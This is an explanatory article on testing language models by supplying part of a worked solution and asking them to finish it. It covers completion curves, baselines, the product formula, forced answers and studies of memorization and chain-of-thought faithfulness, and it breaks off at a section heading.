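# Giving a language model part of a worked solution and asking it to finish: what the test shows about reasoning

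## How the test works

In partial-solution completion, an experimenter gives a language model a multi-step problem and the first part of a worked solution, and the model has to supply the rest. Varying the length of the opening shows how much the model's success depends on the steps it was given. Researchers disagree about whether a model that solves such problems computes its way from one step to the next or reproduces patterns from its training, and they treat this dependence as evidence. Reproduction could mean recall, where the model produces an answer or solution text memorized in training, or template matching, where it continues in a familiar solution form without tracking the values in the particular problem.

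### Tokens and chains of thought

A language model is a program that continues text. It works on tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a digit. Given the tokens x₁, …, xₜ, the model computes a probability for every possible next token:

p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

The software around the model draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Each run is called a forward pass, and its input text is called the model's context. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can lead to different answers.

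A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains, in a separate section before the reply. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a single forward pass is poorly suited to procedures whose number of steps grows with the problem, because the pass has a fixed depth. A model that writes its steps down can record a partial result and use it in later passes. This argument concerns what the architecture permits, and it leaves open whether a given model uses what it has written.

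### Placing a prefix in the context

The experimenter places the first part of a solution or reasoning chain, called the prefix, in the model's context as if it were already written. The test relies on the fact that a forward pass takes in only tokens, with no information about their source. If the experimenter types "3 × 8 = 24" at the start of the model's reasoning section, the next-token probabilities are the same as if the model had generated those tokens itself.

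Anyone who runs a model on their own machines can assemble the whole context and put a prefix wherever they like. Commercial services vary in whether they allow this. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* has a beta feature that accepts the start of an answer, and also a chain of thought, for the model to continue. Anthropic offered something similar, called prefilling, on older Claude models, but not in extended thinking mode, where the model reasons at length before replying. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude Opus 4.6, launched in February 2026, does not support prefilling, and on Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October 2026, a prefill can return an error. According to an Anthropic help page, API users also receive Claude's reasoning as encrypted blocks, so an outside experimenter has no verbatim chain of thought to cut.

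Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are therefore the natural subjects. The two most detailed recent studies tested models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the strongest systems now in use.

### The procedure, with an example

Take this problem. Maya buys 3 boxes of 8 pens. She gives away 6 pens, keeps half of the rest and sells the others for 4 dollars each. How much money does she get? A worked solution has four steps:

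- 3 × 8 = 24 pens.
- 24 − 6 = 18 pens remain.
- 18 ÷ 2 = 9 pens to keep, which leaves 9 to sell.
- 9 × 4 = 36 dollars.

The experimenter then proceeds as follows.

1. Obtain a chain for the problem, here the solution above.
2. Cut it into n steps. Here n = 4.
3. Choose a number k and place the first k steps in the context, after the problem.
4. Obtain a completion. With a forced answer, the experimenter closes the reasoning after the prefix and adds a short cue, so that the model must answer at once. With free continuation, the reasoning stays open and the model may write further steps before it answers.
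5. Compare the final answer with the correct one. The usual score ignores whatever the model wrote on the way.
6. Repeat with several samples per prefix, over many problems and values of k.

The table gives the prompts for three values of k. Each prompt begins with the problem text, which the table leaves out. The words in italics stand for the markers that open and close the reasoning section.

| k | Forced answer | Free continuation |
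|---|---|---|
| 0 | *reasoning opens; reasoning closes* The final answer is: | *reasoning opens* |
| 2 | *reasoning opens* 3 × 8 = 24 pens. 24 − 6 = 18 pens remain. *reasoning closes* The final answer is: | *reasoning opens* 3 × 8 = 24 pens. 24 − 6 = 18 pens remain. |
| 3 | *reasoning opens* 3 × 8 = 24 pens. 24 − 6 = 18 pens remain. 18 ÷ 2 = 9 pens to keep, which leaves 9 to sell. *reasoning closes* The final answer is: | *reasoning opens* 3 × 8 = 24 pens. 24 − 6 = 18 pens remain. 18 ÷ 2 = 9 pens to keep, which leaves 9 to sell. |

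With a forced answer at k = 3, the model has one multiplication left to do. At k = 2, it has to halve 18 and multiply by 4 without writing down the 9, and a model that skipped the halving would answer 72. With free continuation at k = 2, it can write out "18 ÷ 2 = 9" first. It can also redo the supplied steps, or ignore them and solve the problem from scratch. At k = 4, the prefix contains the 36 and the model only has to copy it, which is the clearest case of answer leakage.

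### Origins

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) ran an early version of the test in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. They collected 12,500 competition problems with full written solutions and trained GPT-2, a small language model by today's standards, to give a final answer after seeing part of the solution, which they called a hint. The version with 0.7 billion parameters averaged 6.4% accuracy with no hint and reached only about 40% when the hint included everything except the final answer.

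Two years later, researchers began using truncated chains to study faithfulness, meaning whether a written chain reflects the process that produces the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's own chain after each sentence, starting with an empty chain, and made the model answer from each truncated version. They recorded how often that answer matched the one the model gave after its complete chain, whether or not either was correct. A high match rate on short prefixes suggested that the later steps had little effect on the answer, but it did not by itself show that the model could solve the problem.

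That year, researchers also began using sampled completions to grade single steps. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted to train a reward model, a second model that scores each step of a solution, without paying people to label the steps. They had a "completer" model write eight continuations from a given step and used the answers to label that step. Their soft label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, while their hard label counts the step as good if at least one does. A step with one success in eight therefore gets 0.125 under the soft label and 1 under the hard one. A completion test instead evaluates the completing model, usually by giving it steps the experimenter believes to be right.

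### The completion curve and the baseline

The soft label is also the basic quantity in a completion test. Suppose a problem q has the correct answer a\*, and the model produces m completions from the first k steps, with final answers a₁, …, aₘ. The solve rate at k is

sₖ(q) = (1/m) Σⱼ 1[aⱼ = a\*]

where the term in brackets counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. Averaging sₖ(q) over all problems gives C(k), and the completion curve is C(k) plotted against prefix length. Chains differ in their number of steps, so experimenters often express prefix length as a share, either k/n or a percentage of the chain's tokens.

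The zero-prefix baseline, C(0), is the success rate on the same problems with no steps supplied. The gain from supplying the first k steps is C(k) − C(0). If the model solves 78% of the problems unaided and 80% with two steps supplied, the gain is only 2 percentage points.

Each mode needs its own baseline. C(0) is the model's ordinary performance with free continuation, but with a forced answer it is performance without any written reasoning, which can be much lower. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra word problems, Lanham and colleagues measured 28% accuracy without a chain of thought and 43% with one. Comparing a forced answer at k = 2 with the model's ordinary score would mix the effect of the prefix with the effect of preventing further reasoning.

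The problems must be hard for the model being tested. If it already solves nearly all of them unaided, giving it part of the solution can't raise its accuracy much. The pen problem is too easy to test any current model. To make sure the problems were hard enough, Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, kept only those that a model solved at most once in eight unaided attempts. Five of their fifteen models solved too many of the mathematics problems to leave a usable set.

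Selecting problems that a model solves at most once in eight attempts is a noisy filter. A problem that the model solves one time in five still passes the filter about half the time, since the chance of at most one success in eight attempts is 0.8⁸ + 8 × 0.2 × 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.50. Some of the apparent gain from a prefix can then be due to chance, because the model would probably solve more of the selected problems on a second set of attempts even without the prefix. An experimenter can guard against this by measuring the baseline again with fresh samples after choosing the problems.

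The method of combining samples also affects the shape of the curve. Li and Goyal averaged over eight completions. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, took five and scored the most common answer. If a model is right on 60% of single attempts and its wrong answers all agree, a vote among five independent attempts is right 68% of the time. If it is right on only 20% of single attempts, the vote is right 6% of the time. Voting makes a gradual rise look steeper, so curves scored in these two ways are hard to compare point by point.

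### Who writes the prefix

A prefix can come from a reference solution, from the model's own chain of thought or from a guide model, usually a stronger one. The reference solution is the simplest choice because it is correct and already exists. But people write these solutions for other people, and often put in one line what a model would spread over several. Published solutions may also have been in the model's training data.

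A chain of reasoning the model wrote itself avoids any mismatch of style. But it may contain mistakes, and chains that end in the right answer exist only for problems the model can sometimes solve unaided, so they are a poor source of help on problems it can't solve.

Li and Goyal took partial solutions from three other models, called guides (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and QwQ-32B), and placed each one at the very start of the reasoning, before the tested model had written anything. They were concerned that an opening written by the tested model might already contain an error that would mislead the rest of its reasoning. However, the tested model must then continue text unlike its own. If it fails, the remaining steps may have been too hard, or the model may just be bad at continuing another model's writing. Using several guides helps a little, because a failure that occurs with all of them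 is less likely to be due to one guide's style.

### Where to cut

Lanham and colleagues cut after each sentence, which suited chains that averaged four sentences. Chains from reasoning models are far longer, and experimenters usually cut them by length. Li and Goyal cut at 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the guide's tokens. Cheng and colleagues divided each chain into ten segments of nearly equal length without splitting sentences. They chose the boundaries that minimised Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L/10)², where ℓᵢ is the number of tokens in segment i and L is the number in the whole chain.

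The percentage of tokens in a prefix doesn't measure how much of the work has been done. The first fifth of a chain may only restate the problem, and the last third may check a result already reached. A cut at a fixed token can also fall in the middle of a calculation. In the pen problem, a prefix that stops at "18 ÷ 2 =" leaves the model to work out the 9. Cheng and colleagues therefore treat their prefix positions as coarse indicators of when information becomes useful. A jump in the curve between 60% and 70% means that something in that stretch of text helped, but finding out what requires reading the chain.

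### Forced answers and free continuation

How much computation the model can still do depends on whether it must answer immediately or can continue freely. If it must answer immediately, it has only the forward passes that produce the answer, so the test measures what it can extract from the prefix or work out without writing further steps. Free continuation lets the model write down new partial results, and it may succeed by following the prefix, repairing it or starting again.

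Cheng and colleagues ran both modes on the same chains, so their study shows most clearly how the procedures differ. For problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition with whole-number answers, their forced-answer prompt closed the reasoning and added the cue "Based on the reasoning so far, the final answer is:". For free continuation, they left the reasoning open, let the model write up to 32,768 more tokens, and then added the same cue. The main difference was therefore whether the model could keep writing before the cue.

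A wrong forced answer can come from the interruption itself as well as from missing steps. Developers train reasoning models to finish a chain of reasoning before replying, and such a model may respond oddly when cut off partway. Free continuation mostly avoids this problem, because the model reaches its own stopping point. In a pilot check on AIME, Cheng and colleagues requested the final answer five times from each finished continuation, and all five answers agreed in 96.44% of conditions. Most of the variation between attempts with free continuation therefore arises in the reasoning the model writes after the prefix, so sampling several continuations steadies the estimate more than requesting the answer repeatedly from one.

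## What computation and pattern matching each predict

A completion curve shows how often a model answers correctly, but the model can reach a right answer in several ways. Suppose the prefix in the pen problem ends with "24 − 6 = 18 pens remain" and the model answers 36. At least four processes could have produced that answer.

- In step-by-step computation, the model works out each step from the results before it. It halves 18, multiplies 9 by 4 and gets 36. If the prefix had left 20 pens, it would have answered 40.
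- In recall, the 36 comes from training, so the model would give it even if the prefix left 20 pens. For a problem it has never seen, it has nothing to reproduce.
- In template matching, the model halves the pens because halving is common in such problems. If Maya kept a third of them, it might halve them anyway.
- In answer-first writing, the model settles on 36 early, and the steps it writes afterwards have no effect on the answer.

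Nwadike and colleagues make similar distinctions. They define memorization as near-exact reproduction of training text, and "comprehension" as learned associations that survive a paraphrase, which covers most template matching. Their definition of reasoning is narrower than step-by-step computation because it requires the model to choose each next step, and decide when to stop, based on what it has found so far. A long prefix already contains many of those choices, so a model could compute the rest of a solution without reasoning in their sense.

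Template matching becomes visible when a condition in a familiar problem changes. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) describes a test of 158 pairs of simple text problems in Chinese, mostly at elementary-school level. One problem in each pair is a variant with a subtle but crucial change in a condition. The leading models of the time often lost more than 60% in accuracy on the variants, because they gave the solution to the standard problem.

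Researchers can measure answer-first writing by finding when a model settles on its answer. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, sampled many continuations from successive prefixes of a model's own chain and recorded how often each answer came up. They define the point of commitment as the earliest prefix from which one answer keeps at least a set share of the samples, such as 80%, through to the end of the chain. Across sixteen open-weight models and four datasets, this point varied more between chains from the same model on the same task than between models. Combinations of model and task with higher accuracy also tended to commit earlier. An early commitment may therefore only mean that the problem was easy, and it doesn't show whether the model recalled the answer or computed it in a few forward passes.

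### The product formula

The argument for treating the completion curve as evidence assumes that a model that computes can continue from any valid intermediate state, whoever reached it, so its success depends on the steps that remain. It also assumes that the success of a model that recalls or matches templates depends on how familiar the text is, and that a familiar problem is familiar before anyone supplies a step. If all this is right, the curve should climb as the prefix grows for a computing model and stay flat for a recalling one.

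To put numbers on the climb, let pᵢ be the chance that the model gets step i right when every earlier step is right. Assume that the final answer is right only if all the remaining steps are. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of success after k supplied steps is

S(k) = pₖ₊₁ × pₖ₊₂ × … × pₙ

If a solution has four steps and the model's success rate at each is 0.9, its chance of success with no steps supplied is S(0) = 0.9⁴ = 0.656. Supplying the first one, two or three steps raises this to S(1) = 0.729, S(2) = 0.81 or S(3) = 0.9. Supplying step k multiplies the chance of success by 1/pₖ, where pₖ is the success rate at that step, so supplying a harder step helps more.

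By contrast, a model that recalls the answers to 70% of the problems and fails on the rest has a flat curve at 0.7. Real models may combine processes, so the table includes two mixtures. It also includes computing models whose steps vary in difficulty.

| Model | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computes, 0.9 at every step | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.900 |
| Recalls 70% of answers, fails otherwise | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
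| Acts like the recaller on half of its attempts, computes at 0.9 per step on the other half | 0.678 | 0.715 | 0.755 | 0.800 |
| Recalls 70% of answers, computes the rest at 0.9 per step | 0.897 | 0.919 | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| Computes, 0.973 at every step | 0.896 | 0.921 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Computes, 0.7 at the last step and perfect before it | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Computes, 0.656 at the first step and perfect after it | 0.656 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

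### Different processes can share one curve

The recaller and the computing model with a hard last step have exactly the same curve. The curve for the model that recalls most answers and computes the rest stays within 0.4 percentage points of the curve for a pure computing model that gets each step right with probability 0.973. An experimenter would need more than ten thousand independent completions at each prefix length to tell those two models apart.

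Solve rates on individual problems help a little in telling the two models apart. The partial recaller solves 70% of the problems every time and does much worse on the rest, while the pure computing model does equally well on all of them. But real problems differ in difficulty, and a computing model would also solve the easy ones every time.

This overlap is general. Take any curve that never falls and reaches C(n) = 1 when the prefix is complete. A computing model with pᵢ = C(i−1)/C(i) at each step reproduces it exactly, since in the product

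C(k)/C(k+1) × C(k+1)/C(k+2) × … × C(n−1)/C(n)

everything cancels except C(k)/C(n), which is C(k). Next take a model that computes nothing but completes a memorized solution whenever the prefix is enough to bring it to mind, which happens with probability C(k) after k steps. Its curve is the same. So is the curve of a template matcher that gets each step right as often as the computing model does, because the formula contains only the rates pᵢ and nothing about how the model achieves them.

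Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove a related result for answer distributions, showing that a model's final answer and the way its uncertainty changes along the chain do not determine which answers it favoured on the way. They also find that, in practice, models with similar accuracy differ in how often the correct answer leads from the start and how often it overtakes a wrong one.

The product formula is a stricter test if the experimenter measures the success rate of each step separately, by supplying the first i − 1 steps and grading only step i. The formula then has no free parameters, so the results can contradict it. If the model reaches the right answer more often than the product predicts, it is either correcting its mistakes or getting answers without relying on the steps. A match doesn't rule out template matching, because a template matcher with high success rates on each step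 would also fit the formula.

### Testing the premises

A prefix changes the prompt as well as supplying finished work, and that change can matter by itself. The claim that a computing model can continue from any valid state considers only the finished work. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) joined 500 mathematics problems into 250 pairs in which the second problem did not depend on the first. Four DeepSeek models succeeded on 36.2% of the second problems when the prompt left out the first problem's solution, on 57.2% when it gave the first answer, and on 58.3% when it gave the reasoning as well. Success meant that at least one of several continuations was right. The prompts also differed in their instructions, which may explain part of the 21-point rise from adding the answer. Saved steps can't explain any of it, because solving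 the first problem completed no part of the second.

The claim that success depends on the remaining steps is sounder, but the number of steps is a poor measure of the work left. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how the solve rate changes along a model's own chains of thought, using 128 continuations per prefix. On AIME problems, the solve rate rose sharply within a short stretch of text in 36% to 62% of correct chains, depending on the model. Most of the difficulty seems to lie in a few places, and a prefix that includes one of them can make the rest look easy.

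It is hard to guess by reading a solution which steps will most improve the model's chance of finishing correctly. In one AIME problem about a walker who stops for coffee, the steps that set up and solved the equations for the walking speed helped a small Qwen model little, though a student would find them the hard part. Most of the improvement came later, when the solution substituted the speed into an equation to find the length of the coffee stop.

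Bachmann and colleagues also prove that, among chains that end in the right answer, the average solve rate can only rise or stay level as the chain gets longer. This holds for any process, so it isn't evidence of computation. Let Xₜ be the solve rate after t tokens. Averaged over all chains, Xₜ always equals the starting rate X₀. Keeping only the successful chains gives more weight to those with high solve rates, and the average becomes E[Xₜ²]/X₀. E[Xₜ²] cannot fall as t grows, because the mean of Xₜ is fixed and new tokens cannot reduce the spread around it. For example, if a model guesses blindly among ten answers, its solve rate stays at 0.1 until it writes its guess, then jumps to 1 in the chains that succeed. An experimenter who takes prefixes from a model's own correct chains should therefore expect the average solve rate to rise whatever the model is doing. The rise is not guaranteed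 for prefixes written independently of the model.

The step rates need not be equal or independent. Liu and colleagues point out that, by the chain rule, the rates can be multiplied without independence as long as each is conditional on all earlier steps being correct. But assuming one constant rate can give wrong predictions. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested models on permutation puzzles, where GPT-4o solved 78% of those needing 10 moves. A constant error rate per move would give 0.78³, or 47%, at 30 moves and 29% at 50. GPT-4o actually solved 34% at 30 moves and under 10% beyond 50. Guo and colleagues attribute this to an error rate that grows as the chain gets longer, although deeper puzzles may also be harder to plan. If later steps are more error-prone, a short prefix supplies only the steps the model was most likely to get right, and the curve starts out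 flatter than the equal-rate formula predicts.

Accuracy can also drop suddenly as problems get longer, instead of declining gradually as errors compound. On the algebra test in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), GPT-4o Mini solved every problem with up to four dependent steps and none with five or more, and all seven models scored zero at twelve steps. If errors had compounded at 5% per step, accuracy at twelve steps would have been 54%. For a model like GPT-4o Mini, supplying one step of a five-step problem could raise success from zero to 100%. Success would still depend on the number of steps left, but it would not equal the product of the per-step success rates.

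A correct prefix may also help because it contains no mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a table of words with number values and had them keep a running sum, one word per turn. When the researchers planted errors in a model's earlier outputs, its accuracy on later turns fell, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Reasoning models did not show this effect, but they had no access to their reasoning from earlier turns, so the result may not hold for errors inside a chain that the model is continuing.

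The running-sum task also separates planning, which is deciding what steps to take, from execution, which is carrying them out. A prefix can reveal the plan in its first line. Suppose a model finds the right method half the time and then executes each of four steps correctly 90% of the time. It succeeds 33% of the time without a prefix and 73% with one step supplied, even though the supplied step was easy to execute. A model that has the plan may still fail to carry it out. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models given the solution algorithm for a puzzle still failed at about the same point as without it.

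A model that has memorized a full solution may need the opening lines to retrieve the rest, in which case recall alone would make accuracy rise as more of the solution is given. A model that computes its answers may also do better on familiar material, as GPT-4 did in the shift-cipher experiments described below.

### What an experimenter can conclude from the curve

The completion curve can still answer some questions. If a prefix raises success without giving the answer away, the model is not answering those problems from memory of the question alone, because such a model would ignore the prefix. If a correct prefix lowers success, the product formula is wrong for that model, because supplying steps removes factors below 1 and so should raise the predicted success. The model may do worse because the prefix is written in an unfamiliar style or follows a different method from the one the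 model would normally use. The curve also shows where in the solution a given model has difficulty, and two curves for the same problems can be used to compare two sources of prefixes.

To distinguish computation from template matching, the experimenter has to alter the prefix, because only a model that tracks the values will then give the new answer. Ruling out recall requires new problems, or old ones with changed values. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) applies this logic to models that answer correctly when given none of the reasoning chain. If a model keeps giving the old answer after an edit changes the question's meaning, it has probably memorized that answer, but if it adapts, it may have computed the answer internally. To show that a model is writing answer-first, the experimenter needs to force answers early in the chain and show that later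 changes to the chain don't affect the answer.

### Shift ciphers: three influences on one answer

A model may use both computation and pattern matching on a single problem, though all of these comparisons treat them as alternatives. The clearest evidence comes from Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*. They asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B to decode shift ciphers, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW.

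The task separates three influences that usually go together: the number of steps, how common the shift is online, and how probable the answer is. A shift of n effectively takes min(n, 26 − n) steps, because beyond 13 it is shorter to count round the alphabet the other way. A shift of 13 therefore takes the most steps, but it is also by far the most common online, because forums use it to hide spoilers. The answer can be any string of letters, so experimenters can make it as probable or improbable as they like.

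Prabhakar and colleagues built seven-letter strings of exactly two tokens and sorted them into five groups by the probability GPT-2 gave them. The most probable group had words such as "mariner", and the least probable had nonsense such as "xcbrouw". They tested the models on 100 strings from each group at all 25 shifts.

Without a chain of thought, GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts. When it wrote out one letter at a time, it averaged 32%. It was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so it could carry out the procedure. Its accuracy on letters fell as the shift grew towards 12 and recovered above 20, as expected from the number of steps if each step has some chance of error. Accuracy also spiked at 13, where recall would help most. In a logistic regression, the probability of the answer, the frequency of the shift and the number of steps each had a significant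 effect (p < 10⁻¹⁵).

Each letter is a separate step, so the researchers could compare the written chain with the final answer. The table shows their counts for GPT-4, out of 100 strings per row.

| Answer and shift | Chain right, answer right | Chain right, answer wrong | Chain wrong, answer right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable, shift 4 | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Probable, shift 13 | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
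| Improbable, shift 4 | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Improbable, shift 13 | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

At a shift of 13, GPT-4's accuracy was 70% on probable words and 26% on improbable ones. Of the 70 correct answers on probable words, 55 followed a chain with at least one wrong letter. On probable words, GPT-4 wrote fewer fully correct chains at a shift of 13 than at a shift of 4 (16 against 26) but gave more correct answers (70 against 53), so its higher accuracy at 13 did not come from better steps.

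Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 can decode a word at this shift in two ways, by using the letters it has written or by going straight from the coded word to a memorized decoding, and that its answer depends on the balance between them. A bias toward probable words also corrects some errors. For example, the model may answer "stay" after spelling out S, T, A, Z, which is right only if the Z was a mistake.

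GPT-4 did need to write out the decoded letters, though, as a model that computes the answer should. When the prompt had it write an asterisk in place of each letter, its accuracy fell to about the level without a chain of thought. It also relied on memory and on how likely the answer was. In a completion test, a model that works this way would benefit from supplied letters on unfamiliar shifts, and benefit less on a shift of 13, where it already doesn't need a correct chain.

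The study tested old models on one artificial task, and later work has extended it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which did much better than earlier systems but was still more accurate, and used fewer reasoning tokens, when the task or the answer was probable. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that prompts spelling out a strategy for the whole task helped most on the rarer shifts, and suggests that this is because they tell the model how to wrap round the end of the alphabet. If so, models did worse on rare shifts partly because they lacked that instruction. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) combines letter shifts with changes of letter position into longer sequences. Such tasks suit completion tests because every intermediate state is known exactly.

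### Memorization inside a chain

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, looked for memorization at a finer scale. They studied OLMo 2, a 13-billion-parameter model whose training text can be searched, on four tasks: school word problems, the bare formulas from those problems, counting items in a list, and capitalizing book titles. Each task had an ordinary version and a "long-tail" version with rarer content, such as larger numbers, decimals or base 2. In the long-tail version, accuracy fell from 82.0% to 25.6% on the word problems and from 89.8% to 39.3% on the formulas. The drop does not measure memorization alone, because arithmetic in base 2 takes more work as well as being unfamiliar.

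To get closer to the cause, they took the 20 tokens that the model rated most likely at a given point and checked whether their probabilities rose and fell with their frequency in the training text. A rank correlation near 1 means that the model preferred whatever was most common. They computed three such scores for each token:

- a local score, from how often each candidate follows the words just before it;
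- a mid-range score, from how often it occurs together with influential words earlier in the model's answer;
- a long-range score, from how often it occurs together with influential words in the question.

In one counting problem, the model listed the fruits one by one, then wrongly wrote that an item was "appearing 5" times. The local score for the 5 was 0.81, while the mid-range and long-range scores were 0.24 and 0.03. The phrase is common in training text, and the model seems to have followed it instead of its own list.

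For each task and version, Li and colleagues sampled 200 wrong solutions. They used a reward model to find the first faulty step in each and GPT-4o to mark the wrong tokens in that step. Local memorization had the highest score of the three sources for 67% of the wrong tokens in ordinary word problems and 47% in the long-tail version. Because one source must score highest for every token, these percentages don't show how many errors memorization caused. The accuracy of the scores in locating mistakes is a better indication of its role. The token with the highest score in a faulty step was wrong 31% of the time, compared with 14% for a token chosen at random.

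On ordinary problems, correct steps had higher memorization scores than faulty ones, while on long-tail problems the faulty steps had higher scores. Following common text therefore helps on typical problems but misleads the model on unusual ones. A chain of reasoning can contain a computed step next to a memorized phrase, and the wording of a prefix may trigger a common continuation just where the model takes over.

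Other researchers have looked inside the model for the difference between computation and pattern matching. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) builds on earlier evidence that a single direction in a model's activations can separate inputs that call for reasoning from those that call for factual recall. Because the direction separates whole inputs, this evidence does not yet show which process produced a given step.

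Training experiments offer more control because the researchers know which problems the model has seen. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, trained Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and the others always lie. They scored memorization as the share of puzzles that a model solved in their original form but not after a small change. On training puzzles with eight characters, this score reached about 50%. Yet the same training improved accuracy on unseen puzzles, including puzzles with more or fewer characters, even when the training data had answers without steps. As Llama3-8B trained, the number of memorized puzzles rose, but they made up a smaller share of the training puzzles it solved.

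## Forcing an answer from a partial chain

A model forced to answer can't write any further steps after the prefix. In the pen problem, a model that answers 72 instead of 36 might still get the last two steps right if it could write them out. Forced answers therefore test whether a model can reach the answer without writing the missing steps, not whether it can carry out those steps in writing. This helps show which parts of a chain the model's answer depends on.

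Most forced-answer studies use multiple-choice questions because the experimenter can read the model's probability for every option from a single forward pass. But a model that guesses at random will still be right, on average, on one question in four when there are four options, or one in ten when there are ten.

### Area over the curve

Lanham and colleagues ran their truncation experiment in 2023, before developers had released any reasoning models. They gave eight multiple-choice tasks to a 175-billion-parameter model trained as a dialogue assistant, and sampled and truncated 100 chains for each problem. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) applies the same procedure to reasoning models and calls the resulting sequence of answers, A₀ to Aₙ, an answer trajectory.

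To describe each task with one number, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the forced answer matched the answer after the whole chain, and measured the area above that curve. If m(x) is the match rate when the model sees a share x of its chain, the area over the curve is

AOC = 1 − ∫₀¹ m(x) dx

An AOC of 0 means that the model always gave the same answer as it did with the full chain, even when it was given no sentences. Suppose the match rate for four-sentence chains is 50% with no sentences, 60% with one, 70% with two, 90% with three and 100% with all four. Joining these points with straight lines leaves an area of 0.26 over the curve. Lanham and colleagues calculated the area separately for each chain length and averaged them, giving more weight to the more common lengths.

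| Task | Content | AOC | Accuracy without a chain | Change with a chain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | algebra word problems | 0.44 | 28% | +15.3 |
| LogiQA | logic questions from a civil service exam | 0.26 | 42% | +1.0 |
| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 68% | +3.8 |
| HellaSwag | choosing the right ending for a text | 0.12 | 71% | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA | questions that invite common misconceptions | 0.11 | 59% | +4.4 |
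| OpenBookQA | elementary science | 0.07 | 82% | +2.7 |
| ARC Challenge | harder school science | 0.05 | 88% | +2.3 |
| ARC Easy | easier school science | 0.02 | 96% | +0.8 |

The chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time on the three science tasks and more than 60% of the time on AQuA, where the match rate stayed low until the last two sentences of the chain.

A large area doesn't mean that the chain helped. On LogiQA the chain often changed the answer, but accuracy rose by only one point, so it must have spoiled right answers almost as often as it corrected wrong ones. On HellaSwag accuracy fell, yet the area is the same as for MMLU. Across all eight tasks, the correlation between the area and the accuracy gain is 0.72, but it drops to −0.10 without AQuA.

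A small area is also hard to interpret. On ARC Easy, the model answered 96% of questions correctly without a chain, which left almost nothing for a chain to change.

### Accuracy along a reasoning chain

The area over the curve compares a model's answers only with its own final answer, so it can't show whether the answers improve. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) scored forced answers against the correct ones. They tested five open-weight reasoning models: Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and OpenAI's gpt-oss with 20 and 120 billion.

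The questions came from two benchmarks. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, with four options each. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions in 14 subject areas, with ten options each.

Each model first wrote a full chain for every question. The researchers cut the chain at each 10% of its length in tokens, added text that closed the reasoning, and had the model produce one token. They took the most probable option letter as the answer, and ran the whole experiment three times.

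On GPQA Diamond, the models scored between 30.8% and 42.3% with no chain and between 49.0% and 73.1% with the full chain. On MMLU-Pro, scores rose from between 40.4% and 50.4% to between 61.1% and 79.4%. Accuracy rose over most of the chain, and fastest in the last 40%. Some of that late rise comes from copying, because a finished chain usually contains the answer.

These averages combine gains and losses. On GPQA Diamond, the models answered 7% to 11% of questions correctly with no chain but incorrectly with the full one, compared with 4% to 5% on MMLU-Pro. Some of those early correct answers were probably lucky guesses that the models abandoned after further reasoning. The models also became more confident as the chain went on, whether or not they were right, so high confidence late in a chain is weak evidence of a correct answer.

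Cuts at the same percentage can fall at different stages of the work in different models. On a GPQA question that asks which of four planets is densest, the first tenth of Qwen3-4B's 7,639-token chain discussed two of the planets and part of the third, while the first tenth of gpt-oss-20b's chain broke off in the description of the second. A difference between two models' curves at the 10% mark may therefore reflect how wordy their chains are.

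Qwen3-8B was the only model whose accuracy fell sharply between 90% and 100% of the chain. Ballon and colleagues traced the fall to formatting. Given the full chain, the model used \boxed{}, a LaTeX command for framing a final answer, in about 27% of cases. Scoring allowed only one token, which could be either the formatting or the answer letter. When the model used \boxed{}, the highest-scoring letter was usually A. On MMLU-Pro, it was A in 68% of these cases, compared with 11% of the others.

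Accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 33.6% in the cases with \boxed{} and 71.6% in the rest. With the full chain, Qwen3-8B scored 61.1% overall, well below the smaller Qwen3-4B at 69.7%, but it scored slightly higher than Qwen3-4B when the affected cases were left out for both models.

### Three controls

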